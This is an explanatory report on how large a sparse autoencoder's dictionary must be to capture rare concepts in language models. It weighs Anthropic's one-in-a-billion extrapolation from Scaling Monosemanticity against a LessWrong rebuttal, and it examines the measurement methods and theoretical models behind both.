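# How large a sparse autoencoder's dictionary must be to capture rare features

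## Sparse autoencoders, expansion factors and the two claims in dispute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from the workings of its components. An SAE contains a dictionary, which is a long list of learned directions, and it rebuilds the larger network's state at each step as a sum of a few of them. Researchers must fix the number of entries before training. Published choices range from a few hundred to tens of millions, and larger dictionaries take more compute to train, so it matters how many entries are enough.

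In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic published SAEs with up to 34 million entries for its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inferred from the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a dictionary would need about a billion working entries to have one specifically for a concept that appears once in a billion words or word-pieces. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that dictionaries a thousand times wider than the model's activity are generally unnecessary, and that even a dictionary of the same width gives sparse results. The two claims use some of the same words to mean different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

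### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. The model's design fixes the vector's length, written D here. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has D = 4,096.

Most of the D numbers don't track a single recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analysed a small model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

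The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is something the model itself represents, and most researchers take it to be a direction in the space of activation vectors. The further a vector extends along that direction, the more of the feature is present. A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another, so any additional directions must overlap with others. This causes what *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls interference, where a reading of one feature also includes a little of every overlapping feature present on the same token.

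The interference is tolerable when features are rare. Suppose two features share a single dimension. Feature A pushes the value up, feature B pushes it down, and each is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the other. A positive value then means A and a negative value means B, and this reading is wrong only when both are present, which happens on one token in 10,000. The readout must cut off at zero so that the presence of B does not count as a negative amount of A. Shi and colleagues report that, as the two features become rarer, a readout with this cut-off recovers nearly all of the variation in both, while even the best purely linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained.

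How far large models work like this has not been established. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are in some deep sense made of features, or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. This report therefore distinguishes between features, latents and concepts. A feature is something in the model. A latent is one learned unit of an SAE, and may or may not match a feature. A concept is something a person can name and count mentions of in a text, such as a chemical element. Much of the literature, including Anthropic's papers, calls latents "features", as does the comment on LessWrong. Where a quotation below uses "features" for the entries of a dictionary, it means latents.

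### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE with N latents handles one activation vector **x** at a time. Templeton and colleagues first rescale all the vectors by one constant, so that their average squared length is D. The encoder then gives each latent i an activation:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of D learned weights, bᵢ is a learned constant called the bias, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. This supplies the same sort of cut-off that the two-feature example needed. The decoder adds up the latents' directions, each in proportion to its activation, to give a reconstruction **x̂**:

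$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector **d**ᵢ, also D numbers long, is the learned direction of latent i, and **c** is a learned offset that is the same for every token. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, where 𝔼 stands for the average over the training vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\right]$$

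The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' activations, each multiplied by the length of its **d**ᵢ. In the Sonnet SAEs λ is 5, a value that is meaningful only together with the rescaling. If the penalty left out the length of **d**ᵢ, training could bring it close to zero without changing the reconstruction, by making every fᵢ tiny and every **d**ᵢ long.

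When N is larger than D, a given vector can usually be written as a weighted sum of dictionary directions in infinitely many ways. Bricken and colleagues point out that recovering a long list of activations from a short vector would look impossible without knowing that most of the activations are zero. The L1 penalty builds this assumption into training by making most activations exactly zero.

As an example, let D = 2, N = 4, **c** = (0, 0) and λ = 0.1, and suppose a token's incoming activation vector is **x** = (1.3, 1.6). The meanings in the table are made up, but they draw on a footnote in which Templeton and colleagues remark that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together be enough to specify New York City. The toy dictionary has those two latents, plus one for New York City itself and one for French text.

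| Latent | Direction **d** | Encoder weights **w** | Bias b | **w**·**x** + b | Activation f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In New York state | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2. Large non-capital city | (0, 1) | (−1, 0.75) | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3. French text | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 4. New York City | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.06 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only latent 4 is active. The reconstruction is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which differs from **x** by 0.1 in the first coordinate. The squared error is therefore 0.01, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2, and the loss on this token is 0.21.

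If we delete latent 4 and retrain the encoder, latents 1 and 2 can still rebuild the vector perfectly, with activations of 1.3 and 1.6, but the penalty on them is 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29. This raises the loss, so training favours a dedicated latent for New York City if there is one to spare. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction loses nothing about New York City, but it uses two latents instead of one. This affects how to interpret Anthropic's claim.

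### L0, firing rates, and latents that never fire

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In all three Sonnet SAEs, L0 was below 300 and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors. The firing rate of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. The firing rates of all the latents in a dictionary add up to L0, because both totals count each active latent once per token and average over tokens.

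The largest Sonnet SAE had roughly 12 million latents that fired at all in testing. With an L0 of at most 300, that identity implies that the average latent among them fires on at most about one token in 40,000. A concept found once in a billion tokens is about 25,000 times rarer than that.

A latent is dead if it never fires over a test sample, and alive otherwise. Over a sample of ten million tokens, Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. They hoped better training procedures would reduce these proportions. Dead latents take up memory and computation without contributing to reconstructions, so the number of alive latents is a fairer measure of what a dictionary contains than the total number.

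Under this definition, a working latent can be counted as dead if its concept is very rare. A latent that fired on one token in a billion would fire an average of 0.01 times in a sample of ten million tokens, so it would be counted as dead in about 99% of such samples. Confirming that a dictionary had a billion alive latents of this kind would require testing it on far more tokens than Anthropic used.

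Real latents may be easier to capture, because a latent can fire more often than the concept it is named after appears. Robert AIZI (2024) made this point about the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the Sonnet SAEs, in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted on LessWrong on 3 June. He noted that, by Anthropic's own scoring, the text at a typical token where the latent is active has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only the strongest activations, which AIZI estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph at under a tenth of the total. A latent for a one-in-a-billion concept might also fire weakly on a lot of unrelated text.

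### Expansion factors in use

The expansion factor is the dictionary size divided by the length of the activation vector, N/D. The toy dictionary above has an expansion factor of 2, usually written 2x. Because D varies widely between models, researchers often compare SAEs by this ratio rather than by N alone, as does the LessWrong comment.

Before 2024 the ratios were modest. AIZI recalls that his team mostly worked at 2x. Bricken and colleagues tried ratios from 1x to 256x on a one-layer model whose activation vectors had 512 numbers, and did their detailed analysis at 8x, with 4,096 latents. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compares the large SAEs of 2024 and introduces an open suite of 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Small ratios are still used. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) used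 4x throughout. For OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, the SAE had 16,384 latents for vectors of 4,096 numbers, with λ tuned so that about fifty latents were active at a time.

| Year | SAEs | Dictionary size | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AIZI's team | not stated | mostly 2x |
| 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | 512 to 131,072 | 1x to 256x, mainly 8x |
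| 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 | unpublished |
| 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 128K, 1M and 16M | unpublished |
| 2024 | Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters | 16K to 128K, some up to 1M | 4.6x to 36.6x for the standard sizes |
| 2024 | He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 32K and 128K | 8x and 32x |
| 2026 | Ahmed and colleagues, OpenVLA | 16,384 | 4x |

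The entry for Gemma Scope, an open suite from Google, understates its range. If 16K latents amount to 4.6x on the wider of the two models, then 1M latents, 64 times as many, amount to about 290x on that model and more on the narrower one. Anthropic was therefore not alone in using ratios in the hundreds in 2024, although most of the SAEs that researchers could download were far smaller. The table also mixes methods. The SAEs on GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B have no L1 penalty. During training, they keep the K most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the sparsity, whatever the dictionary size.

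### How wide the Sonnet dictionaries were

The thousandfold figure that the LessWrong comment objects to does not appear in Anthropic's paper. The paper could not give it because Anthropic has kept secret both the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the length of its activation vectors, D. Every expansion factor quoted for these SAEs therefore relies on a guess about D.

AIZI offered two guesses for D, the model's width. The first assumed that Sonnet had the same architecture as GPT-3, which would make D about 12,000 and give the three SAEs ratios of 83x, 333x and 2,833x. The second was meant as an upper bound. Traders on a prediction market mostly put Claude 3 Opus, which is larger than Sonnet, between one and two trillion parameters, so AIZI assumed that Sonnet had at most one trillion. A transformer of the GPT-3 type has roughly 12 × layers × D² parameters, which comes to 1.04 trillion with 96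 layers and D = 30,000. If D is at most 30,000, the ratios are at least 33x, 133x and 1,133x. A commenter on the post thought Sonnet was probably closer in size to Llama-70B, which has a width of about 8,200, and that would make the ratios higher than either guess does.

Excluding dead latents, by contrast, reduces the largest SAE's ratio by nearly two thirds, because only about 12 million of its 34 million latents were alive.

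| Latents counted | If D = 8,200 | If D = 12,000 | If D = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 122x | 83x | 33x |
| 4 million | 488x | 333x | 133x |
| 34 million | 4,146x | 2,833x | 1,133x |
| 12 million (alive in the largest SAE) | 1,463x | 1,000x | 400x |

"A thousandfold" is accurate to within a factor of three or four for the largest Sonnet SAE under most of these assumptions. It is too low for the dictionary implied by Anthropic's rule, where a billion alive latents would mean an expansion factor of about 33,000 at the largest of the three widths and about 122,000 at the smallest.

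### What Anthropic claimed

Templeton and colleagues write that if a concept occurs in the training data only once in a billion tokens, one should expect to need "on the order of a billion alive features" to find one that "uniquely represents that specific concept". They based this claim on hundreds of words, comparing how often each word occurs in text with whether each SAE had a latent for it.

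The frequency in that claim is how often a concept, something a person can search for in a corpus, occurs, not how often a feature inside the model does. The dictionary size counts only alive latents, so the total may have to be much larger. At the death rate of the 34-million SAE, a billion alive latents would take nearly three billion in all. "Should expect" and "on the order of" mark the claim as an extrapolation, from a largest measured case of 12 million alive latents to about eighty times as many.

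The word "uniquely" limits the rule to the size at which a concept gets a latent of its own. Anthropic cautions in the same passage that a concept without a dedicated latent may still be present in the reconstruction, because several related latents can specify it together, as latents 1 and 2 did for New York City in the toy dictionary. A smaller SAE lacks a single latent that one could monitor, or turn up and down, for that concept alone, but Anthropic did not claim that it misses the concept entirely.

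### What the reply claimed

The objection comes from a comment under AIZI's post, not the post itself. AIZI had written that the number of latents surprised him, but that it made sense to look for a lot of them. The commenter, who greeted him as a fellow co-author, went further.

The commenter restates Anthropic's rule that a feature occurring once per billion tokens requires a billion features, then proposes that SAEs find features of whatever dataset they are trained on. The commenter and colleagues had trained an SAE only on chess data, using a version of the language model Pythia fine-tuned on chess, and all of its latents concerned chess. The commenter therefore advises anyone who cares about particular features to train the SAE on many texts that exhibit them. "In general, I don't think you need these 1000x feature expansions", the commenter writes, adding that "even a 1x feature expansion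 will give you sparse features" because of the L1 penalty. On this view, someone who wants a model to have certain personality traits has to disentangle only the features for those traits.

The restatement is looser than the original. It replaces "concept", which one can count in a corpus, with "feature", which nobody can observe directly. It also omits "alive" and "uniquely". Without "uniquely", the rule sounds like a requirement for representing rare things at all, which is easier to object to than the rule Anthropic stated.

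The remark about 1x is about sparsity, which describes how many latents are active on a token or how seldom each one fires. Anthropic's rule is about coverage, meaning whether the dictionary has a latent for a given rare concept. An SAE can have a low L0 and still lack that latent. The 34-million-latent SAE, for example, was sparse but had no latents for many rarely mentioned elements. Sparse activations at 1x are therefore compatible with Anthropic's rule.

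The commenter's advice about data is a more serious challenge. "Once in a billion tokens" is a frequency in the text on which Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs. An experimenter who already knows which concept matters can make it common in the SAE's training data by collecting texts about it. Anthropic's own evidence leaves it uncertain whether that would be enough. Templeton and colleagues used a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so they could not tell how much the appearance of a latent depends on the concept's frequency in the SAE's data and how much on its frequency in Sonnet's.

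## The measurement behind the one-in-a-billion rule

The one-in-a-billion rule comes from an experiment that *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports under the heading "feature completeness". Templeton and colleagues wanted to know how much of a family of concepts their dictionaries covered, for instance whether every major world city had a latent. Latents are numbered but not named after training, so they had to look for each concept in turn.

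### How they searched for a concept's latent

To search for a concept, the researchers ran Sonnet on a short prompt naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They passed the activation vector at the last token through the SAE and took the five latents with the highest activations. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on. A human rater read the explanations and decided whether any of them described the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of what the latent responds to.

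A footnote illustrates the cutoff they used. The explanation "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" does not count, but it would just barely count with "especially" in place of "such as". They add that most cases were much clearer.

The criterion is somewhat looser than the rule built on it. The rule concerns a latent that "uniquely represents" a concept, but the criterion can also accept a latent for one aspect of a concept, or a latent for mid-century physicists in general if Feynman is prominent enough in its explanation. A stricter rater would have found fewer latents, which would raise the required dictionary size.

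When asked, Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-latent SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that Sonnet contains many more features than they had found.

### Counting how often a concept appears

"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined what decides whether a concept gets a latent, using four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). Each category held 100 to 200 concepts. Since there are only 118 elements, that list must have included most of them, even those hardly anyone writes about. Each concept could be expressed in a single word, and the selection favored words with few other common meanings and a wide spread of frequencies.

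"Scaling Monosemanticity" measured a concept's frequency by searching a stand-in for the SAEs' training data for the concept's name with a space on either side. This picks up some false matches, and the paper gives the example of "lead", which is a verb as well as a metal. It also misses real mentions, since a name followed by a comma or a full stop has no space after it. Searching for the English name also misses mentions in other languages, although many of Sonnet's latents respond to the same concept in several languages.

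String searches are especially unreliable for rare things. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing what language models learn from their training text, compared its index of entity mentions with several kinds of string search. Searches for an entity's standard name found fewer passages than the index did for less popular entities, which made up 99.7% of all entities in the corpus, and found nothing for some moderately popular ones. Including alternative names turned up more passages, but much of the gain was probably noise from ambiguous names. Anthropic's preference for unambiguous single words should have reduced the ambiguity, but it doesn't prevent missed mentions.

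If the search missed the same share of mentions for every concept, the results would shift by a constant factor. For example, if it caught only half, every true frequency would be twice the measured one, and a concept that actually appears once in a billion tokens would need two billion alive latents. An error that grows as concepts get rarer would be worse because it would change the slope of the trend, and the billion figure depends on extending that slope.

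### From three curves to a billion latents

For each SAE, Templeton and colleagues plotted the chance that a concept had a latent against the concept's frequency. Common concepts nearly always had one, but very rare concepts did not. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which latents began to appear was similar in all four categories.

In all three SAEs, a concept had even odds of having a latent when its frequency was slightly lower than one divided by the number of alive latents. The table gives this reciprocal for each SAE, calculated from the published dictionary sizes and shares of dead latents.

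| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Alive latents | One divided by alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.03 million | once in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million | once in 11.7 million tokens |

When they rescaled the frequency axis of each curve by the number of alive latents, the three curves nearly overlapped, in an S shape on a logarithmic scale. If f is the concept's frequency (the share of tokens that mention it) and A is the number of alive latents, the finding amounts to

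$$P(\text{the concept has a latent}) \approx g(f \times A)$$

where g is a single rising curve that passes through one half when f × A is slightly below 1. Frequency and dictionary size matter only through their product, which is the number of mentions one would expect in A tokens of text. A concept ten times rarer therefore needs ten times as many alive latents for the same odds. Setting f to one in a billion, and f × A to about 1, gives an A of about a billion.

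On this curve, a dictionary with a billion alive latents has only a little better than a 50% chance of containing one for a given one-in-a-billion concept. Near certainty would require a larger dictionary.

The curves line up because they count only alive latents rather than all latents. The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest, but it reached concepts only about 11 times rarer. However, the alive count is uncertain for rarely firing latents, because the ten-million-token test has about a 43% chance of missing a latent that fires on one token in 11.7 million.

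### How far the billion lies from the data

The largest of the three SAEs has about 11 times as many alive latents as the smallest. A billion alive latents would be 85 times as many as the largest has. On a logarithmic scale, the extrapolation is nearly twice as long as the range of the data, and the trend is based on only three SAEs.

A small error in the slope would still leave the requirement on the order of a billion alive latents. Suppose the even-odds frequency falls in proportion to A^(−0.8), rather than A^(−1) as in Anthropic's rule. The rescaled curves for the smallest and largest SAEs would then be a factor of 1.6 apart, which could look like approximate overlap on a plot covering several powers of ten. Extending this shallower slope from the largest SAE gives a requirement of about 3 billion alive latents, while a steeper slope, A^(−1.2), gives about half a billion.

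The greater risk is that the trend bends somewhere past 12 million. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the trend is connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found roughly this pattern in how often latents fire, in three SAEs that keep only the most active latents on each token. The fitted exponents lay between −1.00 and −1.20, but the fit held only in the middle of the range, and firing rates fell off more steeply among the rarest latents. New latents may also represent things the dictionary already covers. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that occupy several dimensions instead of one direction. These can make the number of features an SAE discovers grow more slowly than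 its dictionary, in which case a billion alive latents would not be enough.

Anthropic also used the same curve to infer how much training data an SAE needs. If a concept must appear some fixed number of times, k, in the training data before an SAE learns a latent for it, then learning a concept with frequency f takes k/f tokens. The rarest concepts a dictionary captures have a frequency of about 1/A, so the SAE needs about k × A tokens, which doubles whenever the number of latents doubles.

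The proportionality has some independent support. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) trained dictionaries of several sizes on up to 1.28 billion tokens and measured how many different activation vectors each could use before it stopped improving. Doubling the dictionary roughly doubled that number, and extra passes over the same vectors did not make up for a lack of new ones. But the paper measured improvement by how much of the activations' variance the SAE explained. An SAE can explain more variance without gaining a latent for any particular rare concept, so the result does not test the concept curve.

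### What a search of five latents can miss

Up to about 300 latents are active on a typical token in these SAEs, but the rater saw explanations for only five. A prompt about Feynman could also activate latents for physicists, surnames, or the twentieth century. If enough of these were more strongly active than a Feynman latent, the search would wrongly count the Feynman latent as missing. The same error would occur if Sonnet's explanation of the right latent were too vague.

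The result for each concept also depended on whether its latent fired strongly on the prompt. A latent's sensitivity is how reliably it fires on text that matches its description. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring sensitivity, and later work suggests that it falls as dictionaries grow. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that average sensitivity in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with 1 million. The decline remained after controlling for how often the latents fire.

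Rare latents may lose the most sensitivity. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and increased both the dictionary size, from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, and the number of latents that could be active at once. Sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. If Sonnet's SAEs behave similarly, Anthropic's search missed some latents that existed, and missed more in the largest SAE than in the smallest, which would make the billion an overestimate. The differences are small, though, compared with the factor of 85 in the extrapolation.

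Anthropic trained only one SAE of each size, so chance in training is another source of error. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) varied only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE, and for the small model Pythia-160M the overlap shrank as the dictionary grew. A London borough missing from the 34-million SAE might well have had a latent in a second run. The curve averages over hundreds of concepts, so it is more reliable than the result for any single concept, but nobody knows how much it would change between runs.

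The measurement also depends on judgement. The paper credits one person, Hoagy Cunningham, with running the completeness analysis and labelling the latents, and gives no figure for how often a second rater would have agreed.

Single words are the easiest concepts to test this way, because one can count them and a rater can tell whether an explanation names them. Neither is possible for a concept like deception, which can run through a whole story without any particular word appearing. The four categories agree, which is good evidence that the curve isn't specific to chemistry or geography. But all four consist of names for concrete things, and nobody has shown that an abstract concept with the same frequency would need the same number of latents.

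### Whether Sonnet or the SAE needed the repetition

Because the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, a missing latent could mean either that the SAE was trained on too few examples of the concept or that Sonnet never formed a clean direction for it. In the second case, no SAE could find such a direction, whatever its size.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) present evidence that models themselves need repetition. They did not use SAEs. They studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, in models whose training text is public. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's internal state for the first item to its state for the second. They then tested whether using the map to edit the first item's state changed the model's answer to one they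 had chosen.

Success on this test correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the two items appeared together in the training text. In the open model OLMo-7B, a reliable linear map formed once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The figure was about 2,000 for GPT-J, another open model, and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether those appearances came early or late in training made no difference.

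OLMo's training text contains about 2 trillion tokens, so a one-in-a-billion concept would occur about 2,000 times, which is within the range of those thresholds. The comparison is loose, because Merullo and colleagues counted pairs of names within a relation, and a concept may need more or fewer mentions to get its own direction. Still, it suggests that the language model could fail to learn a direction for a concept this rare, and a billion latents would then not help.

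The London boroughs suggest the opposite. Sonnet could name all of them, so it had learned about the ones without latents. But it could name a borough without having a single direction for it at the middle layer, which Anthropic examined. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are spread across several layers. They tested only one layer of one model, so their data can't show how often this spread explains a missing latent.

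### Concepts without a latent of their own

The experiment counts a concept as missing when no single latent represents it, even if several latents together specify it. In the toy dictionary, for example, the latents for large non-capital cities and for places in New York state together specified New York City.

Combinations of latents can represent many more concepts than single latents can. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a dictionary needs at least as many latents as concepts for each concept to have its own. But a thousand latents form 499,500 pairs, and larger groups are even more numerous. Most of those combinations would be meaningless, but a dictionary with far fewer than a billion latents could in principle describe a billion rare concepts in terms of common ones.

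But a combination is harder to use than a dedicated latent. For example, a sentence might compare Chicago, a large city that isn't a capital, with Albany, which is in New York state. If the activation vector at some token carries information about both cities, the two latents fire together even though New York City isn't in the text. Someone monitoring the model for New York City would get a false alarm. Turning up both latents to steer the model towards New York City could also produce Buffalo instead.

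Templeton and colleagues did not measure how many of their missing concepts were present as combinations of latents. One way to do so is to train a simple classifier to detect a concept from one latent, train another on the best fifty latents, and compare their accuracy.

### Checks on open models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the frequency curve on an open model. The closest test is in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which used both those kinds of classifier on GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, with eight datasets whose target features were known beforehand. The relationship between dictionary size and accuracy with a single latent was "complex and dataset dependent", whereas accuracy should have risen steadily if bigger dictionaries simply added the missing concepts. The test did not sort features by their frequency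 in training text, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's curve, but it does weaken the case for treating the curve as evidence that any given concept will appear once the dictionary is large enough.

Evidence from image models partly agrees with Anthropic's finding that rare concepts lack dedicated latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled attributes in a collection of bird photographs. Purple underparts had no dedicated latent, which the paper attributes to how few of the photographs show them. Larger dictionaries helped less consistently. On one image model, the matching score for one type of SAE rose more or less steadily up to 2,048 latents, while the score for another type peaked at 512 and then declined.

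The same paper reports scores for an untrained SAE, a control that Anthropic does not report. Larger untrained SAEs also match concepts better, because a larger set of random directions is more likely to include one that fits by chance. Chance matches probably contributed little to the Sonnet results, where a written explanation had to identify the concept, but their contribution is unknown without the control.

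A direct replication looks feasible. Gemma Scope includes SAEs with up to a million latents, and counting mentions is no longer an obstacle, because Merullo and colleagues searched some 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms in roughly a day on 900 processors and have released the code. On a model such as OLMo, one could also train the SAE on a different mixture of text from the model's, to see whether the curve follows frequency in the SAE's training data or in the model's.

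## Why a dictionary learns common features before rare ones

Anthropic's curve shows that common concepts get latents before rare ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath offer an explanation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They model training as dividing an SAE's N latents among the features in the activation vectors, and they assume that training finds the division with the smallest loss.

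### What one latent saves

Suppose each feature is either absent from a token or present with a strength of 1, and that feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens. If the SAE has no latent for feature i, each occurrence adds a squared error of 1, so the feature adds an average of pᵢ per token to the loss. If the SAE has a latent for it, it can reconstruct the feature perfectly, and each occurrence adds only the L1 penalty, λ. The average added loss then falls to λpᵢ per token.

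A latent therefore saves (1 − λ)pᵢ. Since λ is the same for every feature, the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most frequent features. If we number the features from the most frequent down, the expected loss is then

$$L(N)=\lambda\sum_{i\le N}p_i+\sum_{i>N}p_i$$

For example, suppose λ = 0.1 and three features are present on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of tokens. A latent for the most common feature reduces the average loss per token by 0.09, compared with 0.009 for the next and 0.0009 for the rarest. A dictionary with two latents leaves out the rarest feature, however important it is to the person training the SAE, because the loss has no term for importance.

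Real features also differ in strength. For a feature of strength s, the penalty makes a small error worthwhile, so the latent's best activation is s − λ/2 and the saving is p(s − λ/2)². A rare feature that makes up a large part of the activation vector can therefore yield a larger saving than a more common but weaker one. A feature weaker than λ/2 gets no latent, however common it is. In the Sonnet SAEs, where λ is 5, this cutoff would be about 2% of a typical activation vector's length if D is 12,000.

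In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard ranked the latents of a trained SAE and reconstructed activation vectors from only the top-ranked ones. Ranking by mean squared activation, which combines frequency and strength, gave better reconstructions than ranking by frequency alone, however many latents they kept. This suggests that a feature's strength matters as well as its frequency. Frequency can still largely determine the order in which features get latents, because it varies over many orders of magnitude and strength presumably varies much less.

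### Where the assumptions fail

The savings add up feature by feature only if each latent serves a single feature and all features are at right angles to one another. Otherwise, an error on one feature could cancel or worsen an error on another. Michaud and colleagues make both assumptions "for the sake of expedience" and acknowledge that real features violate them. Superposition, for example, prevents features from all being at right angles.

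In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors whose true features they knew. They built vectors of 768 numbers from 16,384 features whose frequencies fell along a Zipf-like curve, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. The allocation model predicts that these latents would represent the 4,096 most frequent features and none of the other 12,288.

None of the five SAE designs recovered the features cleanly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent on how well it detected its best-matching feature, using F1, which penalizes false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best design reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained separately for each of the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97, so the information needed to detect those features was available. The researchers attribute much of the shortfall to the dictionary's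 size, because an SAE with too few latents can lower its squared error by making one latent represent a mixture of features.

Mixing reduces the benefit of giving a rare feature its own latent. If the rare feature usually occurs with a common one, the common feature's latent can point slightly towards it and remove part of the error. The error from not learning the rare feature is then less than p. How much this matters for very rare features is unknown, because even the rarest features in the benchmark had a base frequency of one in 2,000.

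Nested features cause a different problem. A "Labrador" feature, for example, is present only when a "dog" feature is. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studied an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty and no restrictions on its encoder. He proved that the best such dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another does, unless the two point in the same direction. It might instead have one latent for Labradors and another for all other dogs. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found none that broke this condition.

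A common feature's latent may therefore change its meaning when rarer features get their own latents, whereas the allocation model assumes a fixed list of features. Training still favours common things, because a Labrador latent reduces the loss more when the text mentions Labradors more often.

### From a frequency curve to a dictionary size

If a dictionary's N latents represent the N most frequent features, the rarest feature it learns is the Nth most frequent. To learn a one-in-a-billion feature, the dictionary therefore needs as many latents as there are features at least that common. That number depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank.

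Anthropic's largest SAE provides a starting point of about 12 million alive latents and a threshold of about one in 12 million tokens. A one-in-a-billion feature is 83 times rarer. If the frequency of the nth feature is proportional to n^(−a), the required number of latents is

$$N = 12\ \text{million}\times 83^{1/a}$$

| Frequency of the nth feature falls as | Alive latents needed for one in a billion |
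|---|---|
| n^(−1.5) | 230 million |
| n^(−1.2) | 480 million |
| n^(−1) | 1 billion |
| n^(−0.8) | 3 billion |
| n^(−0.57) | 28 billion |

A dictionary needs fewer latents when the curve is steeper. Rare features are rarer on a steep curve, but fewer features have frequencies between one in 12 million and one in a billion, so the dictionary has fewer to learn before it reaches those at one in a billion.

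The overlapping curves in Anthropic's experiment suggest an exponent near −1. If the exponent were −1.5, the rescaled curves for the smallest and largest SAEs would differ by more than a factor of three, a gap that would be hard to mistake for an overlap. But this evidence only covers SAEs with up to 12 million alive latents.

The exponent is still uncertain, because measurements of how often latents fire give different values. Peter and Søgaard's fits gave −1.00 to −1.20, but Michaud and colleagues measured −0.74 in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000, both between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent. If these slopes carried over to Sonnet, the dictionary would need between about half a billion and 28 billion latents, as the table shows. They may not carry over, since these dictionaries are hundreds of times smaller than Anthropic's largest, and a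 latent's firing rate can differ from a feature's frequency.

### Why Zipf's law does not give the billion

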